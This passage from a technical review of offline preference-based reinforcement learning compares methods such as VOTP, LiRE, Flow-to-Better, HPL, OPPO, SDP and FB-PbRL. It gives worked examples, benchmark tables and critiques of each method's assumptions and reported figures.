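The first product is large when $i$ matches A and $j$ matches B, and the second is large when $i$ matches B and $j$ matches A. A negative score means A is labelled as preferred.

In the smallest case there is one labelled pair, with segment 1 preferred to segment 2, and the plan is:

| | Unlabelled clip A | Unlabelled clip B |
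|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Segment 2 (rejected) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Here $R_{12}=-1$ and $R_{21}=1$. The two terms are $-(0.16-0.01)$ and $(0.01-0.16)$, which add up to −0.30. The largest possible score is the number of non-zero entries in $R$ divided by $N^2$, which is $2/4=0.5$. The normalised score is $-0.30/0.5=-0.6$, and A gets the preference.

VOTP keeps a pseudo-label only if the absolute value of its normalised score reaches a threshold. The paper's formula would label weaker pairs as ties, but according to its implementation notes, VOTP drops them. VOTP then trains a reward model on the remaining pairs and the human-labelled ones, and uses it to assign rewards to the logged trajectories for IQL.

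### What the score measures in practice

In the experiments, Luu and colleagues set $M=2$, so each plan matches all the labelled clips to just the two clips under comparison. The formula then becomes much simpler. If no label is a tie and no clip appears twice, the normalised score is

$$\text{average share of sand sent to A by rejected clips}\;-\;\text{average share sent by preferred clips}.$$

In the small example this again gives $0.2-0.8=-0.6$. With ten labelled pairs, exact transport would rank the 20 clips by how much closer they are to A than to B, then send the top ten to A and the rest to B. If eight of the ten sent to A are preferred clips, the score is −0.6. VOTP solves the problem with Sinkhorn's algorithm, a fast method that gives a smoother plan in which most clips are split between A and B.

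The thresholds were 0.15 or 0.2 on D4RL, between 0.35 and 0.45 on Meta-World, and 0.6 on the real robot. At a threshold of 0.6, at least 80% of the preferred clips' sand must go to the same side.

The simplified formula also shows that the method loses information, because it depends only on which clips won and which lost, not on which clips were compared with each other. A clumsy clip that beat a disastrous one counts as fully good, while an excellent clip that lost to a perfect one counts as fully bad. More comparisons per clip would reduce the problem, because each clip would then count in proportion to its wins minus its losses.

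### Results with ten labels

Each simulated test started with ten labelled pairs and was run five times, with 10,000 unlabelled candidates on D4RL and 50,000 on Meta-World. On D4RL, VOTP averaged 92.8, about the same as the 92.4 from true labels for all the pairs. On Meta-World, it averaged 67.6, compared with about 73 from true labels. (The paper prints that last average as 80.1, which doesn't match its four task scores.) The labels-only baseline scored much lower, averaging 65.3 on D4RL and 31.0 on Meta-World.

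Among pairs that the scripted teacher would not call ties, between 90.3% and 98.8% of the pseudo-labels were correct on six of the seven datasets tested. On the seventh, where the task is to sweep a puck into a hole, only 67.0% were correct, yet the policy scored 57.6, almost the same as the 59.0 achieved with true labels. Either the wrong labels were mostly for clips that matter little to a good policy, or the score on this task depends only weakly on the reward.

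Human labels worked nearly as well as scripted ones, with average scores of 75.5 and 78.6 over seven datasets. Most of the difference came from the walker's medium-expert data, where the score was 90.8 with human labels and 108.1 with scripted ones. The human labels for Meta-World came from four people with no background in robotics.

On the real Sawyer arm, VOTP lifted the banana in 80% of trials and opened the drawer in 70%, compared with 50% on both tasks for the labels-only controller with the same five and ten human labels. VOTP's reward model also gave low rewards to a failed banana attempt that the labels-only model partly rewarded. But each controller had only 20 trials across both tasks, with 15 successes for VOTP and 10 for the labels-only controller. Two equally good controllers would produce a gap at least that large in VOTP's favour about one time in ten.

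### Which parts of VOTP matter

Luu and colleagues compared optimal transport with three simpler ways of using the same embeddings. One copied the label of the most similar labelled pair. Another separately averaged the embeddings of the preferred clips and the rejected clips, then compared each new clip with the two averages. A third took a vote of all the labelled pairs, weighted by similarity. Optimal transport did best overall. Comparing clips with the averages did worse than copying from the nearest pair. The weighted vote was better on some tasks but less stable.

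Transport may do better than averaging because it compares each labelled clip with A and B separately and averages only afterwards. Preferred clips can then look quite different from one another, such as a drawer opened from the left and one opened from the right, without merging into an average that resembles neither. This is more likely than the paper's suggestion that averaging discards fine distinctions between pairs, which can't be the whole explanation because VOTP itself ignores which clips were paired when $M=2$.

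The encoder also matters, with video models generally beating image models such as CLIP and R3M, which encode frames without the motion between them. The gap was clearest on the walker and door-opening tasks. S3D, with only 31 million parameters, did well against video models with 208 and 478 million. The choice of distance measure made little difference, as straight-line distance averaged 71.3 over six datasets and cosine distance averaged 70.7.

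Raising the threshold generally helped, up to a point. On the hopper's medium-replay data, the score dropped slightly at the highest setting because too few pairs remained. The researchers chose thresholds within the observed range of scores, which needs no interaction with the environment. However, they also tried two or three values per benchmark, and a purely offline learner would have no policy scores for choosing between them.

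One test of VOTP changed the lighting, textures or background in the unlabelled clips but not the labelled ones. For door- and drawer-opening, the average success rate was 77.6% when the visuals matched and between 73.6% and 81.6% when they were altered. The reward model and policy used the simulator's state, so the changes could affect the results only through the pseudo-labels. S3D is evidently insensitive to many of the visual differences a person would ignore.

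### Getting more from each comparison

A learner limited to ten human answers could also ask better questions. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, LiRE, places clips in a ranked list and uses no pseudo-labels.

Suppose the list already contains seven clips. A person compares a new clip with the fourth. If the new clip is better, they compare it with the sixth, and then with the fifth or the seventh. These three answers fix its position relative to all seven if preferences are *transitive*, meaning anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the person calls two clips equal, the clips share a place. In the experiments, 100 comparisons ranked about 47 clips and produced about 1,130 pairs. The list also shows how strong a preference is, since a clip at the top beats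 more of the others than one in the middle.

LiRE also changes the preference model. In place of the Bradley–Terry formula it uses

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2},$$

with all rewards positive. Sums of 3 and 1 give 0.75. To reach 0.99, the better segment's reward must be 99 times the other's, so this formula stretches the differences among good clips. It also removes the freedom in the zero point: adding 10 to each of 50 steps turns the sums into 503 and 501 and the probability into 0.501. Multiplying every reward by the same number changes nothing.

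Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately with 500 scripted labels on eight Meta-World tasks. Their logs came from the training of half-successful policies, and a zero reward gave poor results on all eight. The average success rates, worked out from the task scores, were:

| | Bradley–Terry formula | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 40.4 | 53.7 |
| Ranked lists | 45.9 | 74.8 |

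Ranked lists and the linear formula each did little without the other, partly because training was short. When the reward model made 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, ranked lists with the ordinary formula rose to 74.6, compared with 56.7 for independent pairs. The linear formula then added only about six points, so the ranked list seems to be the more lasting improvement.

LiRE averaged 66.1 with 200 labels, while independent pairs reached 43.8 with 1,000 labels and the ordinary formula. In a button-pressing test with 200 answers from one of the researchers, LiRE succeeded 90.7% of the time and independent pairs 43.3%, both with the linear formula.

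A ranked list has practical drawbacks. Each question depends on the last answer, so several people can't work on one list at the same time, and old comparisons of random pairs are of little use. A wrong answer early in the search also puts a clip in the wrong half of the list, which creates several wrong pairs. LiRE still held up better than independent pairs when the teacher gave wrong answers up to 30% of the time, probably because each clip takes part in many pairs.

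LiRE's advantage in pairs is much smaller with ten comparisons, which are enough to rank only five or six clips and so give 10 to 15 pairs. Ten independent questions would give 10 pairs but cover 20 different clips. The advantage in pairs grows with the length of the list.

### Generating better trajectories

Flow-to-Better, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Flow to Better*, extends the labels to the whole log and then produces new trajectories for the policy to imitate. It never runs Q-learning on the learned reward:

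1. Fit a model that gives each trajectory a score, using the human labels and the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Score every trajectory in the log and sort the log into blocks, for example 20, from worst to best.
3. Train a *diffusion model*, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Given a trajectory from one block, it learns to generate one like those in the next block up.
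4. Take the 300 best trajectories in the log (100 on Meta-World) and improve them repeatedly with the diffusion model. Keep a new version only if its score is at least 5% higher, or 10% on Meta-World.
5. Train a policy to imitate the best results.

On the hopper's medium-replay data, this raised the average true return of the selected trajectories from 1,441 to 3,079, but raised the best return only from 3,189 to 3,295. The model therefore mostly turned decent trajectories into ones about as good as the best in the log. That is still useful, since imitation needs many good examples and the log had few.

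The argument for Flow-to-Better is that whole trajectories are easier to score than single steps. With 15 labels on that dataset, the predicted trajectory scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the truth, compared with 0.94 for step rewards. But Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of network for both and added up its step rewards to get the trajectory score. Errors on single steps partly cancel in a sum, which would raise the correlation even if the network had not learned the task any better. On one Meta-World task, the correlation was slightly lower for trajectory scores (0.56) than for step rewards (0.60).

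In its own paper's tests, Flow-to-Better averaged 85.5 on D4RL with 15 labels, compared with 90.3 for IQL with true rewards. With 30 labels on five Meta-World tasks, it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 61% for IQL with true rewards. It did worse when the log covered a narrow range of behaviour, because the blocks then differ too little to show what improvement looks like. A run takes up to two days on one graphics card, whereas VOTP takes less than two hours.

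### The three methods on the same budget

Luu and colleagues ran all three methods with ten labels per task:

| Dataset | LiRE | Flow-to-Better | VOTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 52.1 ± 26.9 | 90.5 ± 3.9 | 91.1 ± 4.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 106.3 ± 7.2 | 111.9 ± 0.7 | 105.7 ± 6.0 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.3 ± 16.0 | 62.8 ± 8.8 | 66.3 ± 5.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 109.7 ± 1.1 | 76.5 ± 2.2 | 108.1 ± 2.2 |
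| Open a door | 84.0 ± 4.9 | 43.2 ± 6.6 | 84.0 ± 8.4 |
| Open a drawer | 70.0 ± 6.3 | 52.8 ± 7.2 | 71.2 ± 11.7 |
| Slide a plate | 38.0 ± 7.5 | 41.6 ± 3.6 | 57.6 ± 5.4 |
| Sweep into a hole | 64.0 ± 10.2 | 56.8 ± 13.7 | 57.6 ± 7.4 |

VOTP has the best average on both benchmarks, but its lead over LiRE comes entirely from two datasets, hopper medium-replay and plate-sliding. Over the other six, LiRE averages 84.2 and VOTP 82.2. LiRE's low hopper score may also be due to the labels for that dataset, which came from an existing collection of human answers, whereas LiRE has to choose each question based on the last answer.

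On most of these tasks, LiRE's changes, including a different way for people to answer ten questions, did as much as thousands of pseudo-labels. Luu and colleagues also used LiRE's linear formula in their own reward models on Meta-World, which may explain part of VOTP's lead over SURF there. They say that VOTP and ranked lists should work together but don't test the combination. It looks promising because a ranked list would fill in more of the preference matrix and weight each clip according to its rank, which would recover the lost information described above.

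Flow-to-Better did well on the hopper task but poorly on Meta-World, where it did worse than a zero-reward baseline on the door and drawer tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it because each run took so long that the researchers kept its default settings, while they tuned most of the other methods.

### When both clips are failures

Optimal transport with equal weights must move all the mass from the labelled clips to the two unlabelled clips, half to each. Half of the labelled clips won their comparison and half lost, so this suits a pair with one success and one failure. But if only 10% of the clips in a log are successes, a random pair contains one of each 18% of the time and two failures 81% of the time.

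If A and B are both failures, the mass from the preferred clips still has to go to a failure. That does no harm if one of them came closer to succeeding, since it will probably look more like the preferred clips. But suppose A and B are equally bad, and the arm came from the left in A and from the right in B. If the arm also happens to come from the left in seven of the ten preferred clips and three of the ten rejected ones, exact transport gives a score of $0.3-0.7=-0.4$. That is enough for the pair to pass on D4RL and at some of the Meta-World thresholds, and the reward model learns to favour approaching from the left. Blurring the plan moves the score towards zero, most of all when A and B look alike, but doesn't remove the problem.

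The accuracy figures wouldn't reveal such errors, because they leave out pairs that are truly tied. Larger batches alone don't help. If 20 unlabelled clips include two successes, those two have room for only 10% of the sand. The preferred clips hold 50%, so at least four fifths of their sand lands on failures.

Luu and colleagues defend the equal weights by saying that they draw clips uniformly from the log, so each one appears equally often. That justifies giving each clip the same weight, but it doesn't show that the labelled and unlabelled clips contain the same mix of good and bad behaviour. A version of optimal transport that leaves some of the weight unmoved would relax that assumption but add another setting to choose.

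### When clips look alike but differ in force

VOTP also assumes that what people care about is visible to the encoder. Suppose a robot arm wipes windows and can crack the glass if it presses with more than 40 newtons. In nine of the ten labelled pairs, a person preferred a clip in which the arm cleaned the whole pane to one in which it missed a corner. In the tenth, the person could see a force reading and preferred a wipe at 20 newtons to one at 60 that looked the same.

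The two clips in the tenth pair have nearly the same embedding, so they have nearly the same weight in the score of any unlabelled clip, and their contributions almost cancel. The only label about safety therefore has almost no effect on the pseudo-labels. If the other nine pairs give an average difference of −0.6, the score averaged over all ten is still −0.54.

The problem is worse if pressing harder cleans better, because the hardest wipes then look most like the preferred clips and thousands of pseudo-labels will favour them. The reward model receives force as an input, so it can learn that more force is better. Only one human answer contradicts this, and the pseudo-labels far outnumber it, whereas it was a tenth of the evidence in the labels-only baseline.

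A person who sees only the video would also miss the force, so ten labels given honestly from video alone might fail in the same way. The objection applies where the person has information the encoder lacks or ignores, such as a sensor reading, a sound, or a slight bend in the glass that S3D treats as noise. An encoder that ignores lighting and texture is robust in the distractor test, but the same insensitivity could hide a small difference that matters. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the video model may pass into the learned reward and recommend careful evaluation before any safety-critical use.

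If the difference is visible but the encoder misses it, preference labels can help correct the encoder. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) describes RAPL, a method that uses preference labels to fine-tune a pretrained vision encoder and then builds a reward from optimal transport between the new embeddings. The paper reports needing a fifth as much real human preference data to fine-tune robot policies. RAPL wouldn't help with the window, because no encoder can recover a force that doesn't show in the picture. In that case, the distance between clips would have to include the force reading, and somebody would have to know in advance that force matters.

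A learner can check for problems before training. Because S3D is never trained on the preference labels, the learner can treat each labelled pair in turn as unlabelled and predict its preference from the other nine. In the window example, the tenth pair would get a score near zero, which suggests that the person responded to something the encoder did not capture. Ten such checks are too few to measure accuracy, but they take seconds and require no new labels.

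## Pretraining on reward-free trajectories before using preferences

VOTP relies on a video network trained elsewhere. A learner can also train networks on the robot's own log before anyone labels any of it. The log records which behaviours occur and where they lead, so pretraining on it can reduce what the labels must determine, in one case from all the weights of a neural network to 50 or 100 numbers.

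### Rewards that depend on likely outcomes

An ordinary reward model can overvalue a risky action that happened to turn out well, because it spreads the credit for a preferred clip over all of the clip's steps. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a small gambling task in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. The gamble leads to a good state 10% of the time and to a bad one 90% of the time, while the safe action always leads to a neutral state worth 0. In three of the four labelled comparisons, the preferred clip shows a winning gamble. They trained an ordinary reward model on these labels 500 times. It fit every label in every run, but in almost half of the runs it gave gambling a higher reward than playing safe.

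Their method, HPL, lets the reward depend on what happens next:

1. Train a *variational autoencoder* on unlabelled segments. Its encoder compresses the steps that follow a state and action into a short code $z$, and its decoder reconstructs those steps from the code. A third network, the *prior*, learns which codes are likely given the state and action alone.
2. Fit a reward $r(s,a,z)$ to the preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the code for what actually followed.
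3. Relabel the log with the average of $r(s,a,z)$ over codes drawn from the prior.

The first step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(\text{next steps}\mid s,a,z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid s,a,\text{next steps})\,\|\,f(z\mid s,a)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder, $p$ the decoder and $f$ the prior. The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's codes close to those that the prior predicts, so that codes drawn from the prior in step 3 stand for realistic outcomes.

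Suppose a gamble has a reward of 1 when it wins and −0.5 when it loses. It wins three times out of five in the labelled clips, which would give an average reward of 0.4. In the unlabelled log, it wins at its true rate of one in ten, which gives an average of −0.35.

The gambling example overstates the ordinary model's weakness. Suppose that model gives 1 for gambling, 1 for the good state and −2 for the bad one, with 0 for both steps of the safe path. Ignoring discounting, the gamble's value is $1+0.1\times1+0.9\times(-2)=-0.7$, so an offline algorithm that learns the odds from the log will still choose the safe path. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. HPL probably helps because its reward already includes the odds, so the value function has less to learn.

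They tested HPL with human labels and trained the policies with IQL. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Dataset | Imitating preferred clips | Ordinary reward model | HPL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 22.2 | 64.3 | 83.0 | 97.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 5.2 | 86.3 | 104.0 | 107.4 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 9.0 | 69.5 | 64.1 | 82.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 0.4 | 90.8 | 108.9 | 111.7 |
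| Robot hand with pen, human demonstrations | 36.4 | 14.1 | 70.9 | 78.5 |
| Robot hand with pen, cloned policy | 31.1 | 13.8 | 33.1 | 83.4 |

The labels for the pen tasks come from the *Preference Transformer* collection, which has 100 pairs per dataset. HPL made the largest difference on the human demonstrations, although its standard deviation there was 23.2. On the cloned data, it did only slightly better than imitating the preferred clips.

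Some of the gains are smaller than the differences between two implementations of the same baseline. On the hopper medium-replay data, the ordinary reward model scored 64.3 in Gao and colleagues' experiments and 11.6 in the Preference Transformer experiments. Gao and colleagues say that choices such as how to normalise the rewards can have a large effect.

### One embedding for a whole trajectory

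Kang and colleagues do without step rewards altogether. In their method, OPPO, an encoder turns each trajectory into an embedding $z$, and a policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ learns to reproduce the trajectory's actions when given that embedding. This part needs no labels. The labels then determine a single point $z^*$ in the same space, which stands for the ideal trajectory. For a preferred trajectory with embedding $z^+$ and a rejected one with embedding $z^-$, the loss is

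$$\max\big(\|z^*-z^+\|-\|z^*-z^-\|+m,\;0\big).$$

If $z^*$ is 3 away from the preferred trajectory and 2 away from the rejected one, and the margin $m$ is 1, the loss is 2. Training moves $z^*$ towards the preferred trajectory and away from the rejected one. At test time, the robot follows $\pi(a\mid s,z^*)$.

The policy scored higher with the learned point $z^*$ than with the embedding of the log's highest-return trajectory on eight of nine datasets, so $z^*$ is more than a copy of the best recording. On the hopper's medium data, the scores were 86.3 and 55.8, respectively.

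OPPO alternates between the two losses, and the labels also reshape the encoder, so it isn't pretraining in the strict sense. Kang and colleagues tested a version where the labels changed only $z^*$. On medium-replay data, the score fell from 88.9 to 78.3 for the hopper and from 71.7 to 66.3 for the walker, so most of the performance can be achieved with an encoder trained without labels.

These results used 50,000 scripted labels. On the hopper's medium-expert data, OPPO scored almost as well with 500 labels (104.9 against 108.0). On the medium-replay data, its score dropped from 88.9 to 60.4 with 1,000 labels and to 68.5 with 500. The medium-replay scores don't support Kang and colleagues' description of OPPO as robust to the number of labels.

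### Starting the reward model on poor data

A learner can also pretrain the reward model. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) take 50,000 transitions from a random policy, give each one the lowest possible reward, usually 0, and fit the reward model to these values by ordinary regression. Later preference labels can change the model's predictions, whereas UDS keeps such constant rewards throughout policy training.

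SDP is a method for interactive learning. Once the reward model is pretrained, the robot practises briefly so that people's first answers are about new behaviour rather than random movements. The table shows the final performance of PEBBLE, the interactive method on which SURF builds, with and without SDP when a scripted teacher answers. The first four rows are returns, with a maximum of about 1,000, and the last two are success rates in per cent.

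| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 48 | 226.4 | 533.9 |
| Walker, walk | 100 | 173.9 | 490.1 |
| Cheetah, run | 200 | 582.5 | 704.6 |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 350.2 | 753.2 |
| Open a window | 200 | 34.0 | 54.0 |
| Hammer a nail | 7,500 | 10.0 | 66.0 |

Muslimani and Taylor gave the baselines the same poor data, so extra data alone can't explain SDP's gains. Across nine tasks and four interactive methods, SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of 36 comparisons and never did significant harm. It also helped in a study with 16 people, who gave 40 or 48 answers per run.

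The reward model needs to be pretrained on real poor behaviour. On the walker, pretraining it to output 0 on random numbers instead worked significantly worse, as did starting with every weight at zero. Failing to update the zero rewards in the robot's stored experience as the reward model improved also hurt performance.

An offline learner could use SDP's regression step but not its practice in the environment, and Muslimani and Taylor found that either one alone did worse than both together. Someone would also have to know which recordings show poor behaviour. SDP failed when they gave it data from a fully trained policy, because the reward model learned to assign good behaviour no reward. A log from a random script is safe for this kind of pretraining, but the Sawyer recordings would not be, because half of them are successful.

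### Counting future visits

HPL summarises what follows a step, and OPPO summarises a whole trajectory. FB-PbRL learns where each action leads in the long run, in a form that works for many possible rewards. It comes from Yang and colleagues in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, a different group from the one behind OPRIDE.

FB-PbRL builds on the *successor measure*. For a policy $\pi$ and a set $X$ of states and actions, this is the discounted number of times the robot will visit $X$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$:

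$$M^\pi(s,a,X)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{(s_t,a_t)\in X\}\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

Take $\gamma=0.9$ and a robot that pulls a handle once, after which the drawer stays open for good. The discounted number of visits to "drawer open" is $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$, and the number for everything else is 1, for the first step. If an open drawer earns 1 per step, pulling the handle is worth 9. If touching the handle also costs 2, it is worth 7. The visit counts are the same in both cases, because

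$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}M^\pi\big(s,a,(s',a')\big)\,r(s',a').$$

So a learner that knows the successor measure of a policy can calculate the policy's value for any reward without further training.

### Forward and backward features

A table of visits between every pair of a million steps would have a trillion entries. The *forward–backward* (FB) method, an earlier technique that Yang and colleagues adopt, replaces the table with the product of two short vectors:

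$$M^{\pi_z}\big(s,a,(s',a')\big)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

The backward features $B$ describe a destination, the forward features $F$ describe where an action leads, and $\rho$ is the share of the log that the destination makes up. Substituting this into the formula for $Q$ gives

$$Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^\top z,\qquad z=\mathbb{E}_{(s',a')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[B(s',a')\,r(s',a')\big].$$

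The *task vector* $z$ contains all the information about the reward that the policy needs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it has 50 or 100 entries.

Suppose the drawer is open in a quarter of the log, with $B=(2,0)$ there and $B=(0,\,1.15)$ elsewhere. A reward of 1 for an open drawer gives $z=0.25\times(2,0)=(0.5,0)$. For pulling the handle, $F=(18,\,1.15)$. This reproduces the counts of 9 and 1, since $18\times2\times0.25=9$ and $1.15\times1.15\times0.75\approx1$. The value of pulling the handle is $18\times0.5=9$, as before.

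The forward features take $z$ as an input because the states a robot will visit depend on its task. A robot that should keep the drawer shut, for example, will push it closed after any accidental pull. During pretraining, FB therefore draws many task vectors and learns a policy for each, which chooses the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. Half of the vectors point in random directions, and the other half are the backward features of logged states, each representing the task of reaching that state.

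Training resembles Q-learning, with visits in place of rewards. The predicted future visits from one step should equal the visit the robot makes next plus $\gamma$ times the predicted visits from there on. The second part depends on the action the policy would choose, which may not appear in the log, so there is again a danger of trusting unrecorded actions. Logs with varied behaviour reduce this danger. The plain version did not perform well on the pen task, where the data is narrower, and Yang and colleagues added extra encoders and a term that keeps the policy close to recorded actions.

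### Choosing the task vector from comparisons

When true rewards are available, $z$ is an average over the logged data. Yang and colleagues instead use preferences to search for $z$, and two conditions make this search simple.

First, the reward must be *linear in the backward features*, $r(s,a)=B(s,a)^\top\psi$ for some weight vector $\psi$. In the drawer example, this rules out a penalty for touching the handle, because that step has the same features as every other step with the drawer shut. Substituting the linear reward into the formula for $z$ gives $z=H\psi$, where $H=\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]$.

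Second, the features must be *orthonormal*, meaning that $H$ is the identity matrix. Across the log, the square of each feature then averages 1, and the product of any two different features averages 0. This makes the task vector equal to the list of weights, $z=\psi$. Pretraining includes a penalty that pushes $H$ towards the identity.

Write $\bar B(\sigma)$ for the average backward features over a segment. If the method divides the summed rewards by the segment length, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

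$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z^\top(\bar B(\sigma^+)-\bar B(\sigma^-))}}.$$

Suppose the drawer is open for half of the preferred clip and closed throughout the rejected one. Their average features are $(1,\,0.58)$ and $(0,\,1.15)$, and $z=(0.5,0)$ gives the preferred clip a probability of 0.62. Increasing the first entry of $z$ raises this probability.

Fitting $z$ in this way pulls it towards the features of preferred clips and pushes it away from those of rejected ones. Under the two conditions, the loss has the same form as SimCLR's, a *contrastive* method that trains image networks by drawing matching pictures together and pushing others apart. If $H$ is invertible but isn't the identity, the search still works with a correction by $H^{-1}$.

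With the features frozen, fitting $z$ to the preference labels is logistic regression. The loss is convex in $z$, so if $z$ can have any length, the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it can with a neural network. The full algorithm loses this guarantee because it rescales $z$ to a fixed length, and the surface of a sphere isn't a convex set. However, the rescaling prevents the rewards from inflating as training continues.

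Yang and colleagues say that the method needs no reward model. It needs no separate network, but $B(s,a)^\top z$ is still an estimate of the reward, and it can be wrong. They prove that the policy's shortfall is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest reward error, plus an error from pretraining. For $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, the steps of their proof bound the reward error by a constant times

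$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)/n+\lambda}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda}},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails and $\lambda$ can be any positive number. (Their printed proposition leaves out the square root of the denominator.) The term $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how much the compared clips differ in the combination of features that varies least. Ten comparisons can't cover 100 directions, so $\lambda_{\min}$ is then 0 and the square root stays above 1 for every $\lambda$. Since the theory assumes rewards of about that size, ten labels give no useful guarantee.

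### Fine-tuning the features

If this search finds a vector far from those used to pretrain FB, the pretrained policy for that vector can be poor. A fixed set of features may also blur distinctions that matter for the task.

Fine-tuning addresses both problems. FB-PbRL repeats these updates for a million steps:

1. Train $F$ and $B$ on the log for the current $z$ only, keeping the features close to orthonormal.
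2. Adjust both $z$ and $B$ to fit the preference labels better.
3. Improve the policy for the current $z$.

The forward features no longer have to work for every possible task, so the network can specialize in one. The backward features also change, moving preferred segments closer to $z$. The search is no longer convex, because the labels are again used to train a neural network.

### Results on exploratory data

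Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, each with a maximum return of about 1,000. The logs came from an exploration method that seeks out unfamiliar states without being given a task. Each log had five million transitions. They pretrained once per robot and used the result for four tasks.

A scripted teacher compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments for each task. OPRL, run here with IQL, could choose its own pairs. The scores are averages over five runs:

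| Task | OPRL | FB-PbRL, frozen features | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 214.9 | 714.3 | 961.5 |
| Walker, run | 96.4 | 282.8 | 503.7 |
| Cheetah, run | 115.1 | 207.6 | 249.5 |
| Cheetah, walk | 445.1 | 665.9 | 920.3 |
| Quadruped, walk | 420.6 | 606.1 | 944.2 |
| Quadruped, stand | 917.9 | 886.1 | 991.1 |
| PointMass, top left | 558.1 | 70.2 | 926.6 |
| PointMass, top right | 399.7 | 77.8 | 597.8 |
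| PointMass, bottom left | 338.8 | 116.7 | 752.8 |
| PointMass, bottom right | 53.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |

The fine-tuned version beat OPRL on 15 of the 16 tasks. The frozen version beat OPRL on ten, including every walker and cheetah task, although it used labels to set only 50 or 100 numbers. OPPO scored 219.6 on walker-walk. This low score is unsurprising because OPPO learns to reproduce recorded trajectories, and these recordings contain hardly any good walking.

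Fine-tuning seems to help largely by specializing the model to one task. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave frozen FB features the true rewards of 10,000 transitions, and the resulting policy scored 529.8 on quadruped-walk. Fine-tuned FB-PbRL scored 889.4 using preferences over clips containing the same number of transitions, so further training helped more there than knowing the exact rewards. On walker-walk, true rewards with frozen features did better, scoring 823.6 against 787.0 for preferences with fine-tuning. The paper doesn't include a run fine-tuned on the true reward, which would separate the two effects.

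The extra training takes a lot of time. FB-PbRL took 68.5 hours on a graphics card for the four walker tasks together, including pretraining, while OPRL took 44. Yang and colleagues report that FB-PbRL overtakes the strongest baseline after about an hour of fine-tuning, so a shorter run may often be enough.

### Why fitting a reward first did worse

The obvious way to combine FB with preferences is to fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, relabel the log with it, and calculate $z$ from the learned rewards. Yang and colleagues tried this with frozen features on two walker tasks and got much lower returns than with true rewards. The learned rewards had collapsed towards the middle of the range.

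Compression alone does not explain this. If the learned reward is $0.4+0.2r$ and episodes are equally long, every task keeps its best policy. The task vector becomes $0.4\,\mathbb{E}[B]+0.2z$. If $F$ were exact, the first term would add the same amount to every action's value. But $F$ is approximate, and the useful term is five times smaller than before, so errors in $F$ can outweigh it.

Errors in the ranking of steps are a more direct problem. The average that gives $z$ covers the whole log, including predictions for millions of steps that nobody has judged. Random errors tend to cancel, but if the reward model overrates every step in which the robot leans forward, the errors add up and turn $z$ towards leaning. The direct search uses only the features of the compared clips, and it can choose only among rewards that are linear in features learned from the whole log.

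The comparison after fine-tuning helps to show where FB-PbRL's advantage comes from. These are averages over four tasks per robot:

| Robot | OPRL | FB with a Bradley–Terry reward | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 276.4 | 536.6 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 253.8 | 600.6 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 631.1 | 714.1 | 846.9 |

(The paper's own comparison gives FB-PbRL 794.5 on the walker, which doesn't match its task scores, so the table uses their mean.)

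On the cheetah and the walker, FB with an ordinary reward model already achieved at least two thirds of the gain over OPRL. That part of the gain must come from the FB features or from how FB trains the policy. IQL imitates recorded actions, which hurts when the data come from aimless exploration, whereas FB's policy can choose any action that scores highly under its features. Running OPRL's reward model with an offline algorithm less tied to the recorded actions would show how much of the gain depends on pretraining. The two FB versions also followed different training schedules, so comparing the last two columns doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss.

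### Fewer labels, and human ones

With 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments, people would have to judge up to 800,000 steps, or 16% of the log. Yang and colleagues also ran a much smaller test, drawing every pair from the same 400 segments of 25 steps each. On the quadruped, cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered the average score by only about 10%. One reason may be that the other 1,800 pairs reused those 400 segments and so showed no new behaviour.

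In a separate test with the full-length segments, FB-PbRL still beat every baseline on the quadruped when 20% of the labels were corrupted. But 200 comparisons is twenty times the ten that OPRIDE and VOTP used, and this paper has no result for so few. Its smallest preference set is the 100 human comparisons for the robot hand with the pen. On that task, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 on human demonstrations and 89.0 on data from a cloned policy. DPPO, which trains a policy directly on preferences without a reward model, scored 76.3 and 75.1 respectively.

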